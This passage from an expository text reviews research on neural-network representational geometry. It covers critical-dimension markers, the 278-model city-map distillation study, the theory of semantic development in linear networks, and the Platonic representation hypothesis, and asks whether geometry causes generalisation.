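Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, asked whether the clouds of familiar classes can forecast how well a network will handle unfamiliar ones. Their starting point is a measure of how easy the familiar classes are to separate. Imagine squashing the representation at random into fewer and fewer dimensions, an operation known as a random geometric projection. The *critical dimension* N is the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate the classes at least half the time. It is given by

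N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + R⁻²))

P is the number of classes. D and R are an effective dimension and radius, which give more weight to the parts of each cloud that matter for separating the classes. Ψ, the *effective utility*, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when training shrinks the clouds without making the classes correspondingly easier to separate, and it approaches 0 as the clouds shrink to points.

With two classes, a D of 10, an R of 1 and a Ψ of 0.9, N is 20/1.8, or about 11. With the other values unchanged, reducing D to 8 lowers N to about 9, halving R lowers N to about 4, and reducing Ψ to 0.8 raises N to 12.5. Familiar classes are therefore easier to separate when D and R are low and Ψ is high.

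In the main experiment, Chou and colleagues trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and training method. Each network scored above 99% on its training pictures and between 88% and 95% on new pictures of the same classes. For the OOD test, they froze the networks and trained linear probes on classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet that were not in CIFAR-10.

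Networks with a lower D and a lower Ψ did worse on the new classes. Both correlations were strong and held across network types, sizes and training methods, while accuracy on the familiar classes correlated only weakly and inconsistently with accuracy on the new ones. Measures of neural collapse and of the tunnel effect were less reliable predictors. The comparison somewhat favours the geometric measures, because all the networks had similar accuracy on the familiar classes, which makes a strong correlation with that accuracy harder to detect.

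The forecast has two limits. For corrupted pictures of the *same* classes, such as those with added fog or noise, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. A high dimension is a good sign only in a network that has learned something, since untrained networks have very high dimension and generalise poorly.

#### Twenty networks, two versions each

A second test used 20 published architectures trained on ImageNet, each available in two versions. Version 2 always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that the version with both higher D and higher Ψ would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions. They made no prediction if D and Ψ disagreed or the differences were too small.

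One of the clearer cases was RegNet_Y (800MF). Version 1 had a higher D than version 2 (11.27 against 9.42) and a higher Ψ (0.937 against 0.913). Its accuracy was lower on ImageNet (76.4% against 78.8%), but it scored higher on car models (52.9% against 43.4%).

The markers favoured one version over the other for 14 architectures and were right in 92 of the resulting 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. This gap overstates the markers' advantage, because they favoured version 1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing version 1 would have been right in 85 comparisons (67%). The markers did better than this simple rule only because they correctly favoured version 2 for Wide ResNet.

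The markers were right in 80 of 99 comparisons for convolutional networks, the type used in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but in only 12 of 27 for vision transformers. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, scored between 62% and 76%, so D and Ψ were not clearly better than the alternatives. When fine-tuning could change the whole network, the two versions ended at similar accuracy, though version 1 sometimes learned faster at first.

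These markers rank models but don't predict which category a model will extend, because each gives one number for the whole network, computed from the familiar classes alone. The forecast is therefore the same for two rival categories that sort the same new pictures differently. The experiments also don't show that a low D causes the failures, since the training settings may have affected the geometry and the accuracy separately.

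### Why low and high dimension can both help

The formula for N favours low dimension and the formula for few-shot learning favours high dimension, but they apply to different tasks. For familiar classes, training has determined which differences matter. Variation in any other direction only gives the clouds more room to overlap, so removing it helps. For a new category, nobody knew during training which differences would matter. A direction that was useless for telling dogs from cats may distinguish two breeds of dog.

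The few-shot formula may not explain the results on OOD accuracy. In the formula, higher dimension helps by averaging out chance differences between examples, and this benefit fades as examples accumulate. The probes in the CIFAR-100 test had hundreds of examples per class. A more plausible explanation for that test is that compression had removed distinctions needed to tell the new classes apart, which more examples cannot restore.

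*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) separates these two effects mathematically. In its model, many yes/no tasks depend on the same hidden variables, some of which matter more often than others. When examples are few, the best representation shrinks the less informative variables, because a learner cannot yet tell whether they matter. When examples are plentiful, it expands them, which raises its dimension. Dimension in this model describes the whole set of points rather than one class cloud, but the reason for keeping extra directions is the same.

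The number of training classes also matters and can make compactness an advantage for new classes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measured collapse between two classes by adding the variances of their clouds and dividing by twice the squared distance between their centres. Clouds with a variance of 1 each and centres 2 units apart score 0.25, and complete collapse scores 0. If the clouds are equally large, the score is 1/S, where S is the signal in the few-shot formula.

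Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and tested them on new ones. With more training classes, the training clouds collapsed less, but the clouds of new classes became tighter relative to the distances between them, and accuracy from five examples per class improved. This fits the finding that more training classes give a shorter tunnel. A network that has to distinguish 60 classes cannot discard as much information as one that has to distinguish five, and the information it keeps is more likely to separate new classes too.

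The proof that collapse carries over to new classes assumes that they come from the same distribution as the training classes. Under that assumption, the gap between training classes and new classes shrinks as the number of training classes grows. The guarantee does not cover a network that was trained on everyday objects and must then classify skin lesions.

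## Whether changing the geometry changes the generalisation

Most of the evidence from trained networks so far, including the markers that Chou and colleagues computed, leaves open whether geometry causes generalisation. An argument that it does needs three premises:

1. Geometric measures predict how a model will generalise.
2. Changing the geometry, and nothing else, changes how the model generalises.
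3. Comparable changes that spare the geometry do not.

The first premise alone describes only a correlation. The second could be true merely because any disturbance changes what a network learns, so the argument also needs the third. Kernel regression meets all three by construction, because the kernel, the ridge penalty and the examples determine every prediction. The premises are harder to establish for a network that keeps training all its layers.

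Distances and angles between representations do not fully determine how such a network behaves. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) describes rotating the representations at one layer while leaving the later layers unchanged. The rotation preserves every distance between points but can change the model's behaviour, because the later layers depend on particular directions and now receive different values along them. A new linear probe trained on the rotated points would do as well as before. Conversely, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that a direction can stay stable during training and still have no effect on what the model does.

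### One world, 278 models

The most thorough test comes from Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). It uses an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with two coordinates. The models receive codes for the cities and statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", drawn from seven kinds of geometric task, but not the coordinates, so they have to infer the map from the relations. Yang and Park trained the same small transformer, with six layers and 128 numbers per layer, 278 times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data.

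They then fine-tuned each model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The OOD test mixed cities from the two groups. This is a practical version of Goodman's riddle, because the fine-tuning examples fit both the true rule and any rule that gives the true angle within each group but a different answer when the groups are mixed.

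The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, yet their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always answering with the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation, which excluded 216 of the 278 models. Most models had still learned the task they were fine-tuned on, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions within a group.

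Luck during fine-tuning explains little of the variation in scores. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance. Small differences in loss do not explain the variation either. When Yang and Park took 266 of the models at the point in pretraining where each reached almost exactly the same loss, the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. They also combined the starting weights of each of ten models with the data orders of the other nine, and found that success did not transfer with either the weights or the data order.

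Yang and Park's results count against the first premise. They computed several geometric summaries of each pretrained representation, including the effective number of directions, the distance between the centres of the two groups, and how well a linear map fitted to the coordinates of one group predicted those of the other. None had a correlation with later generalisation larger than 0.16.

A linear probe for the answer itself did better. Yang and Park fitted it before fine-tuning, using only questions within a group. The 27 models in its top tenth included 7 of the 15 that later scored at least 0.30, whereas a random tenth would include one or two. Even so, the probe missed more than half of those 15, and the other 20 models in its top tenth scored below 0.30.

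Linear readability was a much better predictor in the relabelling experiment by Mehri and Schütze, with correlations of about 0.9. But they compared many relations within one model, while Yang and Park compared many models on one task. A measure that ranks categories well within one model can still rank models poorly.

### True coordinates and shuffled ones

In their first intervention, Yang and Park gave the model each city's true coordinates. They used a learned linear function to turn the coordinates into 128 numbers, then added these to the model's representation of that city at every layer after the first, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

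For the control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. Each city still had its own consistent pair of numbers, but those numbers no longer matched its location. Accuracy on mixed questions stayed at 0.17, even though the model reached 0.87 on questions within a group. Marking each city as a single object therefore does not explain the gain.

This is good evidence for the third premise but weaker evidence for the second, because the true coordinates supply facts as well as a layout, including where the Americas lie relative to everywhere else, which an ordinary model has to infer. A stricter control would supply the same facts in an awkward layout, for example by putting the true coordinates through a reversible scrambling function. Also, when Yang and Park removed the coordinates at test time, the model's accuracy dropped to chance or below, so it had relied on the supplied map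 instead of building its own.

### Copying a good model

The second intervention uses only what models have learned for themselves. *Distillation* trains one model to imitate another. Yang and Park took one of their three best models as the teacher and two poor models as recipients. They continued training each recipient on ordinary pretraining text, with a penalty equal to the squared distance between its layer-5 representation and the teacher's:

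|h(x) − h_teacher(x)|²

They kept this penalty on during fine-tuning. In the control, the recipient instead learned to match the teacher's behaviour, meaning the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next character. The table shows accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning. The last column is for a third recipient, which had never been trained on data relating the two groups of cities.

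| What the recipient copied | Poor model A | Poor model B | Model with separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| The teacher's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| The teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Pulling the poor models towards their own original representations did not help, so the penalty alone did not produce the gain. The effect also depended on the teacher. Yang and Park distilled 274 different models into the same recipient. The recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher generalised when they limited changes to the teacher's representation during fine-tuning.

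The behaviour control is less decisive than it appears in the table. The recipients already agreed with the teacher on 81% of next characters, and copying its behaviour raised this only to 83% and 84%. However, the gap between the predicted probabilities fell by more than half, and making the behaviour penalty five times as strong still gave scores of only 0.11 and 0.10. Although 0.28 is a clear improvement, it is far below the 0.90 possible with the true coordinates.

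### Joining two maps

Yang and Park pretrained the model in the last column on data in which no statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Models pretrained this way form two separate maps, and the data contain little information about how the maps fit together. None of 30 fine-tuning runs on these models scored above 0.20 on mixed questions.

Yang and Park added the missing mixed statements after pretraining, for all seven tasks, but none of the 25 runs reached the threshold. The two maps blurred into each other but did not join up. Distilling the representation of a model that had seen mixed statements from the start did work, although the fine-tuning data still contained no mixed questions.

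The teacher had learned facts about both groups together, so the distillation passed on those facts as well as the geometry. But the failed repair suggests that the facts alone were not enough. By that stage, training the model on how the groups were related did not necessarily change its representation in a way that let a new task use those facts.

### How fine-tuning hides a poor representation

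Poor models can fit their fine-tuning data because plain fine-tuning often reshapes the representation until the data fit. Models whose weights changed more tended to generalise worse (correlation −0.40). The difference was concentrated in the layers up to the fifth, which build the representation of the cities. This reshaping is also why distillation needed the penalty during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park dropped it at that stage, the two poor models ended at 0.13 and 0.10.

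To test the explanation, they fine-tuned all 278 models with a penalty on changes to each model's layer-5 representations. They updated the penalty's reference point at intervals, so the representations could change, but only slowly. Accuracy within a group, which had been high for almost every model, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Models that generalised poorly mostly failed to learn the task at all.

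In kernel terms, the penalty pushes fine-tuning towards the lazy regime, where a model can learn a category only if its existing representation favours it. Accuracy within a group under the penalty therefore gives a practical test of generalisation that needs no mixed questions. It distinguished the models that generalised from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.95.

The penalty cannot create a good representation, and it has to be tuned. When Yang and Park held the representation too close to its original state, even models that had generalised well got worse.

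### The same experiment in language models

A world of cities on a flat map is small and unusually tidy, so Yang and Park repeated the distillation with Pythia, a family of public language models. They used the versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters, both tiny by current standards. Each size is available in ten versions trained from different seeds.

The fine-tuning data covered 400 invented people, 60 cities and 20 countries. It included the city each person lived in and the country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included the question of which country the person lived in. The test used this question for the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately. Guessing would score 0.05.

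The worst of the smaller models scored 0.222 after plain fine-tuning. Penalising changes to its own representation at layer 10 of 12 raised this to 0.256, and copying a stronger model's layer-10 representation raised it to 0.403. Copying layer 2 added nothing beyond the penalty's effect. Among the larger models, copying layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised one poor model from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and another from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. The behaviour control is more convincing here than in the world of cities, because it brought agreement on the next token to between 92% and 96% while accuracy stayed close to that of plain fine-tuning.

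Yang and Park chose deep layers and light penalties after trials at layers 8 and 12 failed to beat the control, so the result depends on which layers are copied and how strongly. One of the two larger teachers is also an odd choice of "strong" model, since after plain fine-tuning it scored only 0.30, no better than the model it was meant to improve, and it showed its advantage only under the penalty. More importantly, nobody knows the correct geometry for these invented people and countries. The Pythia experiment supports the claim that representations affect generalisation, but it doesn't identify geometry as the reason.

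### Changing only distances or angles

Distillation copies more than geometry. The penalty compares the two representations number by number, so a rotated copy of the teacher's representation would be penalised heavily even though all its distances and angles were correct. The student therefore also learns the teacher's orientation and anything else encoded at that layer, such as the partial result of a calculation. An experiment that isolates geometry has to transfer only the relations between points, such as their distances and angles.

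In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a method of this kind for image models. They adjusted a large teacher model to match people's choices of the odd one out among three images. They then used the teacher to compute the pairwise similarities within ten million sets of three images, and fine-tuned other models to reproduce the pattern in each set. Rotating a representation does not change these similarities, so each model's representation could keep its own orientation.

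New linear probes trained on one labelled picture per class did better after this treatment in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also improved for every model when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups, for example Dalmatians and schnauzers for training and poodles and German shepherds for testing. But a change in geometry can also be a change in what the model knows. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits before the treatment and near other animals afterwards, so it had also learned something about lizards.

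Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, changed angles instead. In their task, a model is given one of four nonsense words and must answer "left" or "right". Occasionally, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that has learned the structure can reverse its answers to the other three words after one mistake, whereas one that has memorised the answers must relearn the answer for each word.

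In one experiment, language models were fine-tuned with a loss that only made certain directions parallel, which directly raises the parallelism score. For example, it made the step from one hidden rule to the other point the same way whatever the answer and the reward. The share of sessions in which a model reversed its other answers after one mistake rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Ordinary training on the text of the task raised it further, to 76.1%.

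Calculating the loss required labels for the hidden rule on each trial, so training with it also taught the models which distinction mattered. A control equivalent to shuffling the cities' coordinates would make directions parallel for an arbitrary division of the trials. The results by layer provide a partial control, because the loss and labels were the same each time. Applying the loss to the lower third of the layers raised accuracy on the first test of inference by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by 17 and 21 points when the loss was applied to the middle and upper thirds, respectively.

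### Damaging the geometry

If good geometry helps a model generalise, disrupting that geometry should make it generalise worse. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to read house numbers in photographs while penalising the squared cosine between the representations of each pair of images of the same digit. This pushed the representations towards right angles at every hidden layer. The networks still learned their training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell towards the 10% expected from guessing.

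Göring and colleagues conclude that local class geometry is a cause of generalisation. Their experiment shows that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still have useless geometry. However, they measure geometry by the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier on images held out of its training set. That error is itself a measure of generalisation, so it is not surprising that it worsened along with the network's own test error. A penalty of the same strength on pairs of *different* digits would help to show whether any comparable interference does the same damage.

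Adding random noise is a cruder way to change the geometry. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.94 between the rise in effective dimension caused by noise and the change in accuracy. But in two of the three networks, effective dimension rose from about 10 to well over 200 while accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. The third network's accuracy fell by 76 points. Noise also destroys information, so the change in geometry may not have caused the fall in accuracy.

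Any intervention during training can also have side effects. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) mixed the representations of different examples while a network was learning. It notes that this may have altered the gradients and the optimiser's running estimates, so it calls its evidence "interventional" rather than "causal". The same caution applies to every penalty described above.

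### Removing a direction

Instead of reshaping a whole representation, one can take away a single direction while the model learns. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call their version *concept ablation fine-tuning*. They choose directions that represent unwanted concepts and remove them during fine-tuning by geometric projection. If v is a direction of length 1, each representation h becomes

h − (h·v)v

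which leaves nothing along v. Yang and Park cite this work as showing that such removal can steer how the fine-tuned model generalises. It is a different test from steering with a truth direction, which changes a model's answers directly and not what the model learns from examples.

In the stretched version of the cat and dog example, removing a coordinate changes how the learner generalises. The training pictures are a red-cornered cat at (−1, 0) and a yellow-cornered dog at (1, 3), and a nearest-neighbour learner labels a yellow-cornered cat at (−1, 3) "dog". Removing the second coordinate moves that picture to (−1, 0), on top of the training cat, so the learner labels it correctly. Removing the first coordinate instead would make the learner classify by corner colour, even though the training pictures and their labels are the same.

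Removing a concept deletes information as well as changing distances, so it does not meet the strict form of the second premise. In kernel terms, it sets an eigenvalue to zero. It is also an incomplete answer to Goodman, because the experimenter decides which concept is unwanted and so supplies the preference for "dog" over "yellow corner".

### Which geometry, and which premises survive

Even an intervention that changes generalisation may not show which property was responsible. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the true cause. They argue that geometry has the same problem, since one pattern of failure can fit both *rank collapse*, in which representations come to vary along fewer directions, and *manifold shift*, in which the points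 for new inputs move somewhere else.

A probe trained on red-cornered cat and dog pictures may be only 50% accurate on yellow-cornered ones for either of two reasons. The yellow-cornered pictures may all have shifted towards the dogs' side of the boundary, as in the earlier example with parallel arrows, or the yellow-cornered cats and dogs may have collapsed onto the same point. AUROC can distinguish these cases because the collapse lowers it to 0.5 and the shift does not. Moving the boundary fixes the shift but cannot undo the collapse. Lee, Liu and colleagues accordingly ask for geometric measures that distinguish between rival explanations.

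The objection has some force for the 278 models. A poor model might have two maps that fit together badly, a single map with local distortions, or a good map in a form that the later layers cannot use. Yang and Park acknowledge that their interventions do not show which property of the representation determines generalisation, and the near-zero correlations suggest that the usual summaries do not capture it.

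The first premise therefore holds for ranking categories within a model, at least when measured by linear readability, but largely fails for ranking models by the general shape of their representations. The second premise is well supported if "geometry" means the whole representation. If it means only distances and angles, the best evidence comes from copying similarities and making directions parallel, but in both cases the training signal also carried information about what the model had to learn. The third premise has good support in small models, because neither shuffled coordinates nor copied behaviour improved generalisation.

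## How training produces privileged categories, and whether models agree on them

A network starts with random weights, so the categories its representation comes to privilege must depend on the training data, the learning method and those initial weights. For very simple networks, theorists can work out exactly how training produces these categories.

### Canaries, salmon, oaks and roses

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a linear network with one hidden layer. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. A network without the hidden layer could compute the same predictions, but it would learn them in a different order. The table below is a version of the paper's example.

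| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A *singular value decomposition* breaks such a table into modes. Each mode links a pattern over the items to a pattern over the properties, and its *singular value* s measures how much of the table it accounts for. This table has four modes:

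- all four items together (s = √7, or about 2.65)
- animals against plants (s = √3, or about 1.73)
- canary against salmon (s = 1)
- oak against rose (s = 1)

If the weights start out very small, the strength of each mode in the network follows an S-shaped curve from a tiny initial value ε up to s. The time it takes to come within ε of s is

t = (τ/s)·ln(s/ε)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. With ε at 0.001, the network needs about 3.0 units for what all the items share, 4.3 to separate animals from plants, and 6.9 for each of the finer distinctions. Without the hidden layer the time is τ·ln(s/ε), which gives between 6.9 and 7.9 units for every mode. The hidden layer makes the difference because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's, so a mode grows faster the stronger it already is.

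Learning in this order causes temporary mistakes. The network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises to 0.25 when it has learned only what the four items share, and to 0.5 when it has separated animals from plants. It drops to 0 once the network distinguishes the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones, though nobody taught them this.

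The order of learning also determines how the network extends a new property. Suppose it learns that canaries have some unfamiliar property x, and that only the weights from the hidden layer to the new output change. If h is an item's hidden representation, the network then predicts x for another item with strength

h(item)·h(canary) / |h(canary)|²

The table shows this strength at three stages of the earlier training.

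| Modes learned so far | Salmon | Oak or rose |
|---|---|---|
| All items together | 1 | 1 |
| Also animals against plants | 1 | 0.21 |
| Also canary against salmon | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Children's generalisations narrow with age in a similar way. The singular values of the table become the eigenvalues of the hidden layer's kernel. This explains where a helpful kernel might come from, which kernel theory left unexplained. A network acquires one by first learning to predict many other properties.

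Saxe and colleagues also work out when a network can find a category buried in noise. Suppose that K items out of N tend to share L features out of M. Each of these features occurs in a member with probability p, and everything else in the table occurs with probability q. The network learns the category only if its *coherence*

C = [(p − q)²/(q(1 − q))]·KL/√(NM)

is above 1. If the first factor is 1 and there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, the network can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 features (C is 1.26), but not one of 30 items that share 30 (C is 0.71). This explains why "dog" is easier to learn than "red thing that cannot swim", whose members have little else in common.

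But coherence depends on which features are in the table. Suppose someone adds two properties that only the canary and the oak have, and two that only the salmon and the rose have. The division between these pairs now has a singular value of √5, or about 2.24, so the network learns it before it separates animals from plants. The world may well contain few properties that grue things share, as a defender of "green" would say, but the theory takes this as given.

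### When a direction becomes general

A category that is easy to learn in one context may still have a different direction in another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive exact solutions for how such directions become aligned. Each of their items has a shape and a colour. Their *abstraction score* for shape is the parallelism score, here the cosine of the angle between the step from circle to square among red items and the same step among blue ones.

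Only two modes affect this score. One is shape itself, and the other is the XOR of shape and colour, which separates red squares and blue circles from the rest. If ν is the eigenvalue of the XOR mode divided by that of the shape mode, the score is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The solutions show that the score at the end of training depends only on the value of ν in the inputs and its value in the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce:

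final score = (1 − √(ν_inputs·ν_targets)) / (1 + √(ν_inputs·ν_targets))

For example, if ν is 0.25 in the inputs and 1 in the targets, the final score is 0.33. If the targets encode shape and colour, ν_targets is 0 and the score reaches 1, however mixed up the inputs are. The law is symmetrical, so if the targets encode colour and XOR instead, and the inputs contain some trace of XOR, the score for shape falls to −1 and the grue-like category becomes the one with parallel arrows.

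Yang and colleagues also give an approximate formula for how well a probe trained on the shapes of red items will classify the shapes of blue ones, after subtracting the blue items' average. If a probe aligned with the difference between blue squares and blue circles would misclassify 2.3% of them, the probe trained on red items will misclassify 2.3% when the score is 1, about 16% when it is 0.5, and 50% when it is 0.

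These solutions assume that the output layer is always optimal for the current representation and that the data are symmetric between the two values of each property. In practice, the score of a deep image network trained on pictures of simple shapes rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. In the theory, the size of the starting weights determines the highest score reached during training, and deeper networks score higher.

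The type of unit also matters. Networks with smooth S-shaped units behave roughly like linear ones, while in networks of ReLUs the score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Both types of unit reduce the score, because the values leaving the units have less straight structure than the values entering them. Yang and colleagues found the same reduction in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the non-linear step improved both the score and probe transfer. Whether a property seems to have one direction can therefore depend on whether the experimenter reads the layer just before or just after that step.

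### Gaining categories and losing them

A small transformer, though nonlinear, also learned broad categories first. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained it on an artificial language whose words belonged to three nested levels of categories. The only clue to a word's category was which words came before and after it. By step 24,000 the words had separated into the largest categories, with no visible structure inside them. The middle level appeared by step 69,000 and the smallest categories by step 134,000.

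Long training can also destroy categories. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), the same three researchers used a simpler language of 250 words, in which any word of type M must precede a word of type N, and any word of type P must precede a word of type Q. They drew a straight line in representation space from the average M word to the average P word, and fed the model artificial words from points along it. No real word occupied these points, so the model's predictions show whether it treats a category as a region of that space or just a list of known members.

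In the largest of the three models, which represented each word with 128 numbers, the line had divided into an M-like half and a P-like half by step 300. This structure had weakened by step 76,000 and was gone by the end of training at step 500,000. By then, the model assigned N words very little probability even when given the average of all the M words, although it still usually predicted an N word after a real M word. The model with 32 numbers per word lost only part of the structure. The structure remained stable in the model with 8 numbers per word, but that model was trained for only 5,000 steps.

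A second experiment measured how many bits the models needed to specify whole sentences. Someone who knew only the grammar would need about 20.9 bits per sentence, so a model that needs fewer for a training sentence must have memorised something about it. At first, the number of bits fell towards 20.9 for both training sentences and unseen grammatical sentences. In the larger models, it later fell below 20.9 for training sentences and rose for unseen ones.

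In this case, a category starts out as something like Gärdenfors's filled region and ends up as isolated points. But the training conditions were extreme, with the models going over about 8,000 short sentences for hundreds of thousands of steps, and the main measurement covers a single line between two averages. The result does not show that large language models lose their categories during ordinary training.

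### Lemons, airplanes and stereotypes

In ordinary text, a category's properties come with exceptions and conditions. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) examined how language models learn 199 category-feature pairs, such as lemons and yellow. They measured the probability a model assigns to "fast" after "Airplanes are", compared with its most probable next word. They then changed the opening to "Red airplanes are", which should not affect the result, or to describe airplanes with strong or broken engines, which should affect it.

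The models were ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3, whose training texts are public. Larger models passed the test with the irrelevant detail more often. Two of the larger Pythia models passed 95.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the smallest. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model passes whenever "fast" is at least about as probable after "Airplanes are" as after "Red airplanes are". A model that had memorised "Airplanes are fast" and never extended it to red airplanes would also pass.

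The test with a strengthening detail is more informative, and larger models did worse on it. The smallest Pythia model rated the feature higher with the detail than without it for 81.9% of pairs, but the largest OLMo model did so for 49.7%, no better than chance. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the statement without the detail more strongly.

They also classified samples of the training text by how each passage expressed the link between category and feature. Models of every size were least flexible in using the pairs that the text more often stated as flat rules ("skyscrapers are tall"). To check whether the wording was the cause, they trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on children's stories that mentioned invented groups, such as "pezzdens", who are fast. Repeating flat rules reduced flexibility, and a mixture of examples, exceptions and conditions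 improved it.

The experiment by Mun and colleagues shows that the same fact about a category can lead to different generalisations depending on how people write about it. They did not measure geometry, so they cannot say whether the mixture worked by changing the layout of the points. Fifty of the 199 pairs are stereotypes about nationality or gender. A model can learn such a pair well and readily extend it to new people even when the result is false.

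### The argument from convergence

If every model privileged different categories, there would be little reason to think those categories belonged to the world. Two hypotheses suggest that models tend to agree. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which says that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* says that most details of a system have no effect on anything far away from it, so many kinds of learner should learn the same short summaries, as physicists summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of tracking every molecule.

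These hypotheses invite an argument in three steps:

1. Different models converge on the same representation as they improve.
2. The best explanation is that they are all detecting structure in the world.
3. The categories that this representation privileges therefore correspond to natural kinds.

The Platonic hypothesis comes with a mathematical argument for the first step, which Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, summarise. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and compare how often each pair of events occurs together with how often it would by chance:

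PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

Two events that each occur in 10% of scenes and together in 5% have a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of log 5, or about 1.6. Some common training methods push the dot product of two representations towards this value. If each event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures and sentences give the same table of PMI values. An image model and a language model trained this way on unlimited data would then learn representations that differ only by a rotation, so a learner that depends on distances would learn the same categories easily from both.

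Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase for three reasons. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models can find them more easily, and deep networks prefer simple solutions. The last reason weakens the second step of the argument, because some of the agreement would then come from a bias the networks share.

### Same neighbours, different distances

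The main evidence for convergence between images and text came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, Huh and colleagues listed the ten other pictures with the most similar representations in an image model, and the ten whose captions had the most similar representations in a language model. The score is the average share of pictures the two lists have in common, so 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with image models.

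Other measures compare whole tables of similarities. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size alone can inflate these scores. Representations with many dimensions score as somewhat similar even if they are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely. For example, a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs.

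To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption goes with which picture many times and find the score c that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if the real score s is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with c at 0.20 becomes 0.125. Over 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured by a standard measure of overall similarity, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

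You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes both the scale and whether distances count. They connected all 1,024 points in each model using the shortest set of links and measured how many links two models shared. Agreement on these links also tended to rise with model size, and across model pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with agreement on neighbours. They conclude that the models share large-scale structure too. However, the two measures overlap by construction, because the shortest set always includes each point's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the set.

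When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, agreement dropped at both scales. Under a rule that cuts a shared link to 0.39 of its weight if the distances differ by 10%, the models kept 39% of their agreement on neighbours and 35% on the larger structure. A stricter rule must lower the score, so the more important result is that the advantage of larger models shrank as the rule became stricter.

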